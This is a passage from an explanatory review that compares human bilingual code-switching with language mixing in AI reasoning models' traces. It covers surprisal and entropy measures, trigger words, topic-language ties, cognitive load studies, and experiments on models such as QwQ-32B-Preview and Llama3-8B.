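They used translation software to put the same 1,476 forum sentences entirely into English, keeping the English word the writer had chosen. They then computed surprisal with two 5-gram models, one trained on English Wikipedia text and one on Chinese. For the main comparison they left out 26% of the sentences because their switched words, such as "lease", "queen" (a size of bed) and "PhD", were too specialised for a model trained on Wikipedia to estimate reliably. They did much the same for 6,171 spoken utterances from Mandarin-English conversations and interviews in South-East Asia.

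The Chinese results agreed with the earlier study. In the forum posts, a Chinese word at a former switch point was about 1 bit more surprising than its partner in the matched sentence. Both were much more surprising than other Chinese words, by 4.39 bits at the former switch points and 3.41 bits at the matched points. Most of the 4.39-bit difference therefore comes from the kind of place where switches occur, often a noun with some content, and only about a quarter is associated with the switch itself.

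The English words were even less predictable than their Chinese equivalents. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel divided each word's surprisal by the average for its language, so that a language with generally higher values would not distort the comparison. The difference was still significant in both writing and speech. For the forum posts, they repeated the test with two neural language models, GPT-2 for English and a similar one for Chinese, and got the same result.

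This counts against the idea that people switch only because the English word comes more easily. It also makes the correlation between surprisal and switching harder to interpret, since a writer who switched apparently moved from an unpredictable word to an even less predictable one. The researchers speculate that the switch may warn the listener that something difficult is coming, but they say their design can't prove this.

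They also checked whether people switch because the English word is more exact. Three native Mandarin speakers compared the two versions of 148 sentences and judged the Chinese at least as precise as the English in more than two-thirds of cases. Their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's α of 0.218, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the evidence is weak, but it gives little support to the view that most switches are for precision.

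One reason for caution about the main comparison is that dividing by a language's average may not make English and Chinese comparable. English text is full of highly predictable words such as "the" and "of", which pull its average down, and Chinese has no articles. An English noun might therefore be further above the English average than a Chinese noun is above the Chinese average, whether or not anyone switched. A better test would compare the switched words with the matched words from the other sentences, in both languages.

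The English sentences were also machine translations. The researchers chose a Chinese service, Youdao, because Google Translate produced less fluent English with more surprising words, so the values depend partly on the translator. Each 5-gram model for speech had fewer than 200,000 words of training text, compared with more than 100 million for writing, so its estimates for uncommon words must be rough.

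A more basic problem is that a 5-gram model describes what writers in general tend to write next. In the Basque picture-naming experiments, a person's own speed mattered, not the average. A student who has talked about basements in English all year may find the English word very quickly, however rare it is on Wikipedia. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence against one simple version of the ease-of-production account, which treats general predictability as a measure of ease, but weaker evidence against the idea that the individual found the English word easier.

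### Uncertainty about the word and about the language

A language model's next-token probabilities can be read directly instead of being estimated from outside, so their entropy is easy to calculate. But when entropy is high at a switch point, it isn't obvious what the model is uncertain about. It might give similar probabilities to several Chinese words, or to one Chinese word and one English word.

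We can separate these cases exactly. Suppose that every token *w* belongs to one language ℓ. The probability of the token is then the probability of its language multiplied by the probability of the token within that language:

*P*(*w*) = *P*(ℓ) × *P*(*w* | ℓ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ *P*(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(ℓ) − log₂ *P*(*w* | ℓ)

The surprisal of a token is thus the surprisal of its language plus the surprisal of the token once the language is known. Averaging both sides over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives

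*H*(token) = *H*(language) + Σ *P*(ℓ) *H*(token | ℓ)

Here *H*(language) is the language entropy, −Σ *P*(ℓ) log₂ *P*(ℓ). The last term averages the entropy within each language, weighted by that language's probability.

In an invented example, a model partway through a Chinese trace gives "undefined" a probability of 0.45 and three Chinese options probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The token entropy is 1.78 bits. English has a total probability of 0.45 and Chinese 0.55, so the language entropy is 0.99 bits, almost the maximum of 1 bit for two languages. The entropy within English is zero because there is only one English option. The entropy within Chinese is 1.44 bits, which contributes 0.79 bits when weighted by the 0.55 probability of Chinese. Adding this to the language entropy gives the total of 1.78 bits.

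Greedy decoding would output "undefined" here, although Chinese is the more probable language, because the probability of continuing in Chinese is split between three tokens that are each less probable than the English one. Greedy decoding can therefore pass over the more probable language when it has several acceptable ways to say something and the other language has only one.

A switch doesn't require high language entropy, however. If "polynomial" had a probability of 0.95 in a Chinese sentence and the Chinese options shared the other 0.05, the model would probably switch to English, but the language entropy would be only 0.29 bits. This could happen with technical terms that are nearly always in English in the training data. Token entropy can also be high when there is no uncertainty about the language. At the start of a sentence, the model might give 所以 ("so") a probability of 0.4, and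 但是 ("but") and 或者 ("or") 0.3 each. The token entropy is then 1.57 bits, but the language entropy is zero.

The uncertainty in that last case is about what to do next. "So" would lead to a conclusion, "but" to an objection and "or" to another approach. With 无意义 and 未定义, the uncertainty is about how to word a step. Both kinds count toward the entropy within a language, and the formula can't separate them. To do that, a researcher would have to sample many continuations from the same point and check whether they made different mathematical moves or only used different words.

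Expressions of doubt can also appear in a trace where token entropy is low. One of Li and colleagues' traces includes the English sentence "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product". The sentence is about a possible error, but the word "mistake" is probably close to certain after "maybe I made a". Counting words such as "maybe" therefore doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about its next token.

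People can also have useful information about a word's language even when the word is hard to predict. In the Czech guessing game, listeners found the words that speakers said in English harder to guess than the words said in Czech. But their first guess was in English 38.4% of the time for the English words, compared with 23.6% for the Czech words.

Some tokens, such as digits and the letter *x* in a formula, belong to neither language. The researcher has to either give them their own category or leave them out and rescale the other probabilities. Mathematical traces contain so many of these tokens that the choice could noticeably change the results.

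### Flat distributions and confusion points

The idea that models switch language where the distribution is flat (many tokens have similar probabilities) goes back at least to 2024, before reasoning models were widely available. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary chat models in 15 languages and called the place where an answer first goes into the wrong language a "confusion point". In a small sample of 15 Chinese answers, entropy, which is higher when the distribution is flatter, averaged 1.228 at nine confusion points and 0.356 elsewhere.

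They also found that a high sampling temperature made the problem worse. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probability distribution from which the software draws each token. Suppose a Chinese token has a 90% chance and an English one 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the English token's chance rises to 25%, and at 0.3, the setting in the main experiments, it falls below 0.1%.

Sampling may produce part of the link between flat distributions and switching. In their main experiments, Marchisio and colleagues drew each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reached 75%. If the top token alone had more than 75%, no other token could appear, so a less probable token could begin a switch only where the distribution was fairly flat. Sampling can't explain the switches of QwQ-32B-Preview, because Li and colleagues used greedy decoding.

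The comparison with "elsewhere" is also flawed. Many tokens are almost fixed by what comes before them, such as the second half of a Chinese word or the closing bracket of a formula. These tokens lower the average entropy and are unlikely places for a switch to begin. A fair comparison would match each switch point with a similar place where the model could have switched but stayed in Chinese, such as the start of another noun in the same kind of sentence. In the human data, this sort of matching removed about three-quarters of the raw difference in surprisal. The difference between 1.228 and 0.356 might shrink too.

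*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examines in more detail what happens at a confusion point in Llama3-8B, a small Meta model that was trained mostly on English text and is not a reasoning model. Given everyday prompts in 15 languages, such as a Korean question about what concrete is made of, the model answered entirely in the prompt's language only 36.5% of the time. Llama3-8B-multilingual, a version with extra training in many languages, did so 96.8% of the time.

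In each answer that went wrong, the researchers replaced the token at the confusion point with the corresponding token from the multilingual version's answer to the same prompt, then let Llama3-8B continue on its own. This raised the share of answers entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9% overall, and from 19.3% to 57.3% for Chinese prompts.

The experiment shows that the first token in a new language strongly affects what follows. Once an English token is in the text, it becomes part of the context for every later token and makes more English likely. This might help explain why a reasoning trace sometimes stays in English for several sentences after a switch, although the experiment used a different kind of model and task. The experiment doesn't explain why the model produced the English token in the first place. Replacing that token would have worked equally well whether the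 model had given English a probability of 95% or had found the two languages almost equally likely.

Nie and colleagues also examined the ten most probable tokens at each of the model's layers, its successive stages of computation. They used TunedLens, a method that translates the state of an intermediate layer into token predictions. English tokens dominated in the early and middle layers for all four languages tested this way (Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese). When the model went on to produce the right language, that language's tokens overtook the English ones in the last few layers. Just before a confusion point, English stayed ahead.

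This looks more like a late step that failed to happen than like hesitation between languages. If English had most of the probability at these points, the language entropy could have been fairly low. But we can't be certain, because the researchers didn't report entropy, and the published results average the share of each language over many answers. An average of 70% English could come from distributions that were all split 70 to 30, which would mean high language entropy throughout, or from a mixture of distributions that were almost entirely English and others that were mostly Arabic, which would mean low entropy.

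In a further experiment, they tried to reduce the confusion by switching off 100 of the model's neurons that contributed much more to confusion points in Llama3-8B than in the multilingual version. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%. The model's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell only slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%, and its accuracy at judging whether reviews were positive or negative hardly changed. The choice of language therefore depends partly on parts of the model that matter much less for these tasks. This makes it plausible that a model could strongly favour one answer and still put it in the wrong language.

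Li and colleagues used a reasoning model's language entropy to choose where to force artificial switches when they trained their classifier. The model's natural switches may fall in other places. Finding out would require comparing the language entropy at natural switch points with that at matched points where the model stayed in Chinese. Neither the Marchisio nor the Nie study makes that comparison, and ranking the candidate tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did for translation, doesn't replace it.

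Even a matched comparison would need careful interpretation, because language entropy will be higher at almost any switch point. Where a Chinese trace continues in Chinese, the model often gives Chinese nearly all the probability, and at 99.9% the language entropy is only about 0.01 bits. Where an English token is the most likely, Chinese must have much less of the probability, which raises language entropy even at the confident switch to "polynomial" in the invented example. Higher entropy within Chinese would be more informative, because it would mean that no Chinese option was clearly the most likely.

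### Why the human and model figures are not the same measure

The surprisal figures for people and the entropy figures for models come from different measurements, so together they don't establish that people switch at surprising words and models at uncertain ones. Calvillo and colleagues used a separate model, trained only on Chinese, to calculate the surprisal of a Chinese word that the writer didn't use. The entropy figures come from the model that switches, which has tokens from both languages in its vocabulary.

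The human finding would reverse if surprisal were measured with the model's own probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the first token of every switch has the lowest surprisal of any token available at that point. In the invented example, "undefined" has a surprisal of 1.15 bits and the best Chinese option has 1.74. A researcher who asked whether QwQ-32B-Preview switches at tokens with high surprisal under its own probabilities would have to answer no before looking at any data.

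A closer equivalent to the human study would translate the English words in the traces into Chinese, match them with words from passages where the model stayed in Chinese, and use a separate Chinese model to measure how predictable both sets are. If the translated words were less predictable, models would share the pattern that Calvillo and colleagues found in people. The cause could still differ, because the separate model might give a mathematical term a low probability simply for being rare in Chinese text.

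Entropy is harder to compare between people and models. The 5-gram model used only the previous four words and had no access to the writer's intention, whereas a reasoning model's entropy reflects the whole problem and everything already in the trace. The 5-gram model's entropy therefore measures the uncertainty of an outside reader with very little context. Its failure to predict switching in people leaves open whether writers switch when they themselves are unsure how to continue. To measure a writer's own entropy as we measure a model's, we would have to return the same person to the same moment many times and count the words they chose.

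## Topics tied to a language, and words that set off a switch

Many of the English words in the Pittsburgh forum posts, such as "lease" and "basement", have to do with renting a home in America. The students who wrote the posts probably dealt with landlords in English, so the subject alone may have drawn them towards English, regardless of how predictable the next Chinese word was. A nearby word may also have set off the switch, since someone who has just typed the name of an American street may write the next word in English too.

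A tie between a subject and a language builds up over years, and it should make switching more likely for as long as the conversation stays on that subject. The effect of a recent word should fade within a sentence or so. The two effects are easy to confuse, because people who talk about American flats also mention more American names.

### Subjects and languages in people

The psycholinguist François Grosjean pointed out that bilinguals usually learn and use each of their languages for different purposes, in different parts of life and with different people. He called this the complementarity principle. *Triggered codeswitching* (Broersma and de Bot, 2006) describes a typical case of three young men in Utrecht who spoke only Moroccan Arabic with their parents but Dutch in most situations outside the home. Someone like this may know the Dutch words for everything at school and the Arabic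 words for everything in the kitchen, but not the reverse.

The principle overlaps with the explanations based on missing and slow words, because a person who studied chemistry in English will lack some of the Spanish terms and be slow to find others. But if the subject itself brings English to mind, the speaker should also use English for "because" and "the next step", which they know well in Spanish. This could explain why some switches last for several sentences.

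Arithmetic is the best-known case of knowledge that seems to depend on a language. Spelke and Tsivkin (*Language and Number*, 2001) taught Russian-English bilingual students new arithmetic and new facts, some in Russian and some in English, then tested them on all of it in both languages. The students retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language in which they had learned them, even when they were part of a fact about history or geography. They retrieved approximate numbers and facts without numbers equally well in either language.

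A bilingual who needs to recall an exact sum learned in the other language therefore has a reason to switch. The experiment doesn't show that people do switch, because the researchers chose the language of each test. The students could also recall historical facts without numbers in either language, whichever one they had learned them in, which suggests that learning a subject in one language doesn't tie the whole subject to that language.

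The result is hard to apply to reasoning models. A person who reads "7 × 8" still has to say or think the numbers in some language, but a model writes the same digits whether its trace is in Chinese or English. The human evidence for a tie to one language is strongest for exact calculation, which is also the part of a mathematical trace that needs words least. If models have such ties, they are more likely to involve the sentences around the calculation.

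### Which subjects draw more mixing

Wang and colleagues directly compared language mixing across 18 subjects, from world religions and sociology to college physics, by giving reasoning models multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. They split each trace into lines and used fastText to identify the language of each line. They measured mixing as the entropy of the languages' shares of the lines, which is zero when all the lines are in the same language. This measure describes finished text, unlike the language entropy of a model's next token.

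Entropy was higher in science, technology and mathematics subjects than in the humanities, the social sciences and other subjects, such as management. Wang and colleagues also found more mixing on harder problems, but the models were about as accurate on the scientific subjects as on the others, so the researchers attribute the difference in entropy to subject type rather than difficulty.

The differences among the scientific subjects don't fit very well with a natural explanation, that the models learned their science mostly from English text. At high-school level, the entropy for QwQ-32B was 0.14 in computer science, 0.20 in chemistry, 0.26 in physics and 0.34 in mathematics. The order was the same for all ten models in the comparison, except that physics and mathematics tied in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Computer science had the lowest entropy, but if English sources were the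 main cause, we would expect it to be near the top, since programming keywords and much of the field's vocabulary come from English.

The order looks more like a ranking of subjects by how many formulas they use. This could be a measurement problem, because fastText has little text to classify in a line of mostly symbols. Wang and colleagues label a line "unknown" when fastText's confidence is below 0.5, and they note that such lines usually mix languages or contain mostly symbols. If unknown lines count as their own category, formulas raise the entropy without any change of language. Even if they don't, fastText may confidently assign a short equation with a few Latin letters to the wrong language. A trace about world religions would be less affected because it has few such lines.

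The measure also can't identify a tie between a subject and a language. Wang and colleagues say they average each language's share over all the answers before calculating the entropy. A model that answered half of the Hindi questions entirely in Hindi and the other half entirely in English would get a high score, although no trace contained a switch. A model that always did Hindi mathematics in English would score zero, despite having the strongest possible tie between subject and language. To find such ties, a researcher would need the share of English in each subject.

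Another possible cause is the training. Developers apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly to mathematics and code. If that training increases language mixing, mathematics traces would contain more of it, even if the model did not associate mathematics with English in particular.

### Chinese examination problems

If a model switches to the language in which it knows a subject best, it should stay in Chinese for the kind of problem that appears mostly in Chinese. Li and colleagues tested this with 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview each question in Chinese and in English, as they had done with MATH500. They also used 30 harder problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

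| Problem set | Original language | Problems | Solved in Chinese | Solved in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | Chinese | 118 | 87.7% | 84.3% |
| MATH500 | English | 500 | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| AIME 2024 | English | 30 | 36.7% | 53.3% |

In all three sets, the model did better in the problems' original language. The differences are only about four gaokao problems, ten MATH500 problems and five AIME problems, so any one of them could be chance. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned each kind of problem mainly in its original language. Slightly awkward translations would produce the same pattern, though Li and colleagues reviewed and corrected theirs by hand.

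The model solved more of the Chinese gaokao questions when the researchers prevented it from using English than when it could use either language. The same restriction had lowered its accuracy on MATH500. Li and colleagues conclude that the model is better at gaokao problems in Chinese but still switches to English by default, which generally helps but lowers its accuracy on these questions.

If this is right, the model doesn't simply switch to the language in which it performs best on the subject. These problems were already in its stronger language for them, and it still switched. The evidence is thin, because each gaokao problem is worth 0.85 percentage points and Li and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, though they report one for MATH500.

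The result is compatible with a looser tie between topic and language. English may be tied to mathematical working in general, because so much of the model's training text combines the two, and the link between gaokao problems and Chinese may be too weak to outweigh this. Similarly, an engineer who trained in English might keep slipping into English while helping a niece prepare for the gaokao, even though he learned the methods she needs in Chinese at school. In people, habit and knowledge usually favour the same language, since using a language for a subject strengthens both. The gaokao result suggests that they can favour different languages in a model.

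On gaokao problems, English may have helped at some points in a trace, even though the model did better over whole traces without it. Li and colleagues' classifier, which forced or blocked language switches, slightly raised accuracy on these problems, and 66.8% of its interventions favoured English.

A more direct test would compare how often the model switches language on gaokao questions and on MATH500 questions that take it equally long to solve. If it switched less on the gaokao questions, the subject would have some influence on its choice of language, even if not enough to keep it in Chinese.

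Questions about a particular culture would be another good place to look. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) made a model reason in the language of the question on a test that includes culture-specific items, and the gains were small and inconsistent. But the test was translated from English, so a question in Bengali may have nothing to do with Bengal. Questions originally written in Bengali about Bengali life would be more informative.

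### Trigger words

The idea that one word can set off a switch comes from Michael Clyne, a linguist who studied immigrants in Australia. He noticed that people often switched near words that belonged to both of their languages. These included proper names and cognates, which are words with a similar form and meaning in two languages, such as English "apple" and Dutch *appel*. He thought such words made it easier for the speaker to switch to the other language.

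Clyne's evidence consisted of examples. Bilingual conversations contain many names and switches, so a switch will sometimes come next to a name by chance. Broersma and de Bot therefore tested the idea statistically on recordings of the three friends in Utrecht. In one of their examples, a speaker says in Arabic that they went to Paris, to Xalid, and straight after the name switches to Dutch with *met z'n tweeën* ("the two of us").

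The speakers switched language on eight (13.6%) of the 59 words that came directly after a trigger word (and not also before another one). They switched on 3.1% of words that weren't next to a trigger word and 3.0% of words directly before a trigger word.

The low switching rate before trigger words helps separate triggering from the effect of topic. If the friends switched to Dutch because they associated the topic with Dutch, they should also have switched more often on the words before a name. They didn't, although with only 67 such words, the researchers could have missed a small increase.

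Broersma and de Bot also proposed a different account of triggering. According to most models of speech production, speakers choose words, and therefore their language, before they put the words in order. A trigger word should then affect other words the speaker is choosing at about the same time, wherever they end up in the sentence. So the researchers divided the conversations into clauses with at most one main verb each. They found a switch within or at the start of 29.6% of clauses with a trigger word, compared with 12.6% of other clauses.

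They prefer this version because they still found the effect it predicts after removing the switches that directly followed a trigger word. They no longer found the effect predicted by Clyne's original version after removing the switches that shared a clause with a trigger word, but that left only two switches directly after a trigger word, too few to show much either way. The clause comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers didn't adjust for clause length, and a longer clause has more room for both a name and a switch.

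Later work mostly supports triggering. *Interactive Alignment and Lexical Triggering of Code-Switching in Bilingual Dialogue* (Kootstra, Dijkstra and van Hell, 2020) describes a much larger study of Welsh-English conversations, *Triggered codeswitching* (Broersma, Carter and colleagues, 2020). Utterances with a cognate were more likely to contain a switch, and the likelihood rose with the number of cognates. A cognate could also affect the same speaker's next clause. *Triggered code-switching* (Broersma, 2011) reports a picture-naming experiment in which Dutch-English bilinguals who had to switch did so faster after a cognate. Because those switches were required, the experiment concerns the effort of switching rather than what people choose to do in conversation.

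### When a trigger works

Kootstra and colleagues tested whether a trigger word alone is enough to make someone switch language. Thirty-six Dutch students took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner read out either an all-Dutch sentence or one that changed to English partway, such as "*De jager legt de roos* on the chair" ("The hunter puts the rose on the chair"). The student then described a similar picture in Dutch, English or both. The students had already seen the Dutch and English names of everything in the pictures, so they probably didn't switch because they lacked a word.

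Some pictures showed something whose name is a cognate, such as a baby (*baby* in Dutch). Others showed something whose Dutch name is a false friend, a word that resembles an unrelated English word, as *rok* ("skirt") resembles "rock". The rest showed things with ordinary names. The table gives the share of the students' descriptions that mixed the two languages.

| Picture contained | After an all-Dutch sentence | After a mixed sentence |
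|---|---|---|
| Cognate | 2.2% | 15.0% |
| False friend | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| Ordinary word | 3.4% | 9.3% |

The partner's last sentence mattered most. Cognates were associated with more switching only when the partner had just switched, and false friends had no significant effect. Kootstra and colleagues infer that a trigger word can make a switch more likely when both languages are already active, but has little effect otherwise. The result for cognates was only just significant (p = 0.042), and it partly reflects the unusually low switching rate of 2.2% after all-Dutch sentences. The partner's sentence also contained a cognate whenever the student's picture did, so either cognate could have caused the effect.

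In a second experiment, which used no cognates, 30 other students switched languages in 22.5% of their descriptions after a mixed sentence, 19.7% after an all-English one and 16.0% after an all-Dutch one. Kootstra and colleagues take this to mean that people respond to the languages they have just heard and don't merely copy the act of switching. They report very strong statistical support for treating the English and Dutch sentences separately (p < 0.001), which is surprising because the students switched in 58 of 295 descriptions after English and 47 of 293 after Dutch, a difference of only 11. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment seems to be weaker evidence for it than the reported statistics suggest.

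### Names and formulas in a Chinese trace

Chinese and English share few cognates, so the closest things to trigger words in a Chinese trace are names in Latin letters and mathematical notation, which readers of both languages understand. In the polar coordinates trace, QwQ-32B-Preview writes in Chinese that the range of the angle is 0 ≤ θ < 2π, then switches to English with the word "which". This looks like triggering, but the same trace also returns to Chinese straight after *y* = 3, and a mathematical text has so many formulas that some switches will follow one by chance.

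Li and colleagues delete the notation before they count switches, so their totals can't show whether switches cluster after formulas. Someone with the original traces could test this using Broersma and de Bot's method, by comparing how often the language switches at words directly after a formula, directly before one, and elsewhere. The same test could be used for names. In "Cauchy 方程" (Cauchy equation), the word after the name is Chinese, so the name didn't set off a switch there.

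In the traces, the model also switches language around stock phrases. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes writes "wait a minute" in English and then writes in Chinese that it needs to confirm a conclusion. It also sometimes gives the answer in Chinese and then adds the English heading "Final Answer". Li and colleagues suggest that the model picked up these phrases from examples in its training. The phrases may instead be signs of self-checking that the model hasn't matched well across languages.

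These English phrases are themselves switches, so calling them triggers wouldn't explain why they appeared. They look more like the result of a lasting tie between English and a particular step in the working, rather than a subject. If most of the worked solutions in training ended with "Final Answer", the model would tend to end a solution in any language with those words. The tie isn't complete, since one of the published gaokao traces ends with the same heading in Chinese, 最终答案.

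The phrases could still trigger further English, but the published examples are mixed. After one "maybe", the model returns immediately to Chinese to write that it needs to find a polynomial. After another, it continues in English and writes that it may have made a mistake. In the gaokao trace, the model writes "Wait, no, in standard notation" and then returns to Chinese. A few words later, it would have written 表达式 ("expression") if the classifier hadn't forced it to repeat the English word "notation", so the recent English phrase would not have led to another English word there without the intervention.

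### Quoting the question

Yong and colleagues studied a case in which the model reasons in English and the foreign words come from the question. They used the s1 models, which are multilingual Qwen models trained to imitate 1,000 English reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. The original Qwen models answered mathematics questions in the language of the question, but after this brief training they reasoned mostly in English.

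When s1 answered primary-school mathematics problems in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were entirely in English. Most of the others followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues call "quote-and-think". One Japanese problem asks how many rolls of fibre a robe needs if it takes two rolls of blue and half as much white. The model quotes the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, explains it in English, and works out from the wording that "half" refers to the blue. It also makes up a different Japanese phrase to consider how the answer would change. Yong and colleagues trace this pattern to the English training examples, which also quote parts of the question before reasoning about them.

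The quotation preserves the exact wording of the problem, which matters and which a translation might lose. This explains the switch better than missing vocabulary or a tie between mathematics and Japanese would. The quotation also doesn't seem to trigger Japanese. A trigger should make the following words more likely to be Japanese, but the model returns to English as soon as the quotation ends. The quotation marks may help, since they mark the foreign words as temporary for a reader, and probably for a model. At least 70% of the other sentences that mixed languages also took their foreign words from the question, but without quotation marks, so they would be a better place to look for triggering.

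Russian is a possible exception. With Russian questions, s1 more often moved from English into whole sentences of Russian and back. If those sentences tended to follow a Russian quotation, a quoted phrase might sometimes set off a longer switch.

### How to find a trigger in a model

In another experiment, Yong and colleagues come close to testing triggering, although their aim was to make s1 reason in the language of each question. In one version, they waited until the model had finished reasoning in English, then added the word "Wait" in the question's language and let the model continue. In another, they began the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, let me try to figure this out" and also added the translated "Wait" later.

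The 32-billion-parameter model produced 96.2% of its tokens in the intended language with the translated opening sentence, but only 19.4% with the translated "Wait" alone. The share with "Wait" was 30.4% for languages with plenty of training data and 0.2% for Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Some of the gap between the two methods may come from how the tokens were counted, because a "Wait" that arrives after a long English passage leaves less text to change. But that can hardly explain the 0.2%, which shows that in those four languages, adding the translated "Wait" to the end of an English trace almost never led the model to continue in the same language.

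A few words can set the language of an entire trace if they come at the beginning, when little besides the question precedes them, but they have much less effect after pages of English. This fits with Nie and colleagues' finding that changing the first wrong-language token in a chat model's answer often kept the rest in the right language. The effect also resembles how Kootstra and colleagues' students responded to the language of the previous sentence. It differs from triggering in Clyne's sense, because a trigger word is supposed to work by belonging to both languages, and a Japanese "Wait" belongs to only one.

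To separate these effects, a researcher could take Chinese traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, cut each one off just after the model had written "wait a minute", and make a second copy with the Chinese equivalent, 等一下, in its place. The model would then continue both copies. Because only the phrase would differ between them, any difference in the amount of English that followed would have to come from it. The researcher should also record the total probability of English at each of the next few tokens, because a phrase could raise it from 1% to 20% without changing the output under greedy decoding. The same method would work for the quotations in s1, with an English translation in place of the Japanese phrase.

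To test for trigger words themselves, the researcher would compare "Cauchy" with 柯西, or a formula with the same statement in Chinese words, and add an ordinary English word as a further comparison. If the model just continues in whatever language it last used, the ordinary English word should lead to at least as much English as the name. If belonging to both languages matters, as Clyne thought, the name should have the larger effect. It would also be worth running each comparison both in traces that were entirely in Chinese up to that point and in traces that already contained some English, since the Dutch students' cognates seemed to trigger switches only after someone had just switched.

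## Mental load and hard problems

A bilingual who is tired or busy may accidentally say a word in the wrong language, even when neither the topic nor a nearby word seems to prompt it. Psychologists call the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory cognitive load. Describing a picture while keeping a phone number in mind is a heavier load than describing the picture alone, because both tasks need the same capacity. If heavy loads make people switch, hard problems might have a similar effect on reasoning models. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes switched entirely to English when it couldn't solve a problem.

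The argument about people goes as follows:

1. Both of a bilingual's languages are active, even when only one is in use.
2. Speaking one language therefore requires inhibiting (suppressing) the other.
3. Inhibition uses a limited resource.
4. A demanding task uses up the same resource, so inhibition weakens and the other language slips out.

The evidence is good for the first of these claims and gets weaker from there.

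### Switch costs and inhibition

*Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* (Gade, Declerck and colleagues, 2021) cites a large body of research in which both of a bilingual person's languages were generally active, even when the person had reason to use only one. Psychologists disagree more about what keeps the other language out of the person's speech.

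David Green's inhibitory control model (1998) holds that bilingual people speak one language by suppressing the other. A stronger language comes to mind more readily, so it should need more suppression. Meuter and Allport reported an effect that seemed to confirm this in *Bilingual language switching in naming* (1999). Their bilingual participants named numerals in their first or second language, and the required language changed unpredictably. Participants were slower when the language had just changed than when it stayed the same, a delay called a switch cost.

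They were also slower to name a number when switching from their second language to their first than when switching from their first to their second. This is surprising, because switching to the language they knew better should have been easier. The inhibition account can explain it. A Spanish speaker who has to say "seven" in English must suppress Spanish strongly, and the suppression hasn't worn off when they have to name the next number in Spanish.

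Later studies did not always find this asymmetry, and Bobb and Wodniecka (2013) note in *Language switching in picture naming* that some researchers doubt whether switch costs reveal inhibition at all. Gade and colleagues combined the results of 73 studies and found a clear switch cost, averaging 65.75 milliseconds for switches into the stronger language and 52.70 milliseconds for switches into the weaker one. They estimated the difference at about 12 milliseconds, with a 95% credible interval from roughly −11 to 34, so the true difference could be zero.

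A switch cost alone is poor evidence for inhibition, since people might need extra time to change languages for other reasons. The difference in cost between switching into the stronger language and into the weaker one was more specific evidence, but it proved unreliable. Some studies found equal switch costs even in learners who were clearly stronger in their native language, in whom the difference should have been easiest to see. Albert Costa and his colleagues proposed that very proficient bilinguals can consider only the words of the language they want, so they would not need to suppress the other. Inhibition may still help people keep to one language, but its best-known evidence is weaker than it seemed in 1999.

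### Does a heavier load weaken control?

The claim that language control uses a limited resource comes mostly from research on attention in general. Özkara, Cedden and colleagues (2025), in *Code-switching and cognitive control*, review a theory by the psychologist Todd Braver that distinguishes two ways of staying on task. In proactive control, a person keeps the goal in mind all the time, which takes much of their attention and leaves less working memory for other things. In reactive control, they deal with interference only when it arises. This is less demanding but easier to disrupt, and people tend to rely on it when they expect a heavy memory load.

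Applied to language, the theory suggests that a busy speaker stops suppressing English in advance and instead tries to block each English word as it comes up, so the speaker would presumably still say some of them. This makes the load argument plausible, but Braver developed his theory for tasks such as naming the ink colour of a printed word, not for bilingual conversation.

Differences between people also provide some evidence. Özkara and colleagues describe a study of French Canadian bilinguals in which those who said they often switched unintentionally had weaker inhibition. In another study, people who reported more unintended switching did worse at changing between two tasks. Both studies relied on self-reported switching habits. They also compared people with generally stronger or weaker control, rather than testing how one person's switching changes when a task gets harder.

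In *The effect of cognitive load on code-switching*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 31 Chinese-English bilinguals to recall pictures in three sessions, with more things to attend to each time. In the third session, when participants reported the highest load, they switched languages within a clause significantly less.

This is the opposite of what the load argument predicts. It is only one small experiment, and practice or tiredness could have contributed if the sessions always ran in order of increasing load. Load and participants' attitudes to code-switching both helped predict how much a person switched in the second session, but neither did in the third. Still, this is the most direct test of the argument, and the participants spoke the same two languages that QwQ-32B-Preview mixes.

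### A failure of control or a use of it

The load argument treats a switch as a failure to keep the other language out. In the control process model, which Green and Li Wei proposed in 2014, speakers' control of their languages also produces their switches. Özkara and colleagues explain the model using its own image of gates that let words into the plan for a sentence. When a situation calls for one language, the gate for the other stays shut. Among people who mix freely, the second gate can be "on the latch", so that a suitable word can get through, or both gates can stand open.

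On this view, free switching saves effort, because speakers don't have to suppress one language and then recover it. Green and Jubin Abutalebi had earlier described opportunistic planning, in which bilinguals use whatever words are at hand from either language. Beatty-Martínez, Navarro-Torres and Dussias argued in 2020 that code-switching can be this kind of strategy, used to do a task better. Li and colleagues similarly write that switching lets people put more mental effort into the problem itself, citing a study of students in a foreign-language classroom who turned to their first language to solve problems.

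The two views disagree about what a speaker loses under mental load. Suppose a Chinese-English bilingual has to describe pictures while counting tones. If switches are leaks, English words should slip out even when the speaker is told to use only Chinese. If switches save effort, the speaker should switch more when free to do so, but an instruction to use only Chinese should prevent it. Both views predict more switching when the speaker is free to switch, so an experiment would need both conditions to show which view is right.

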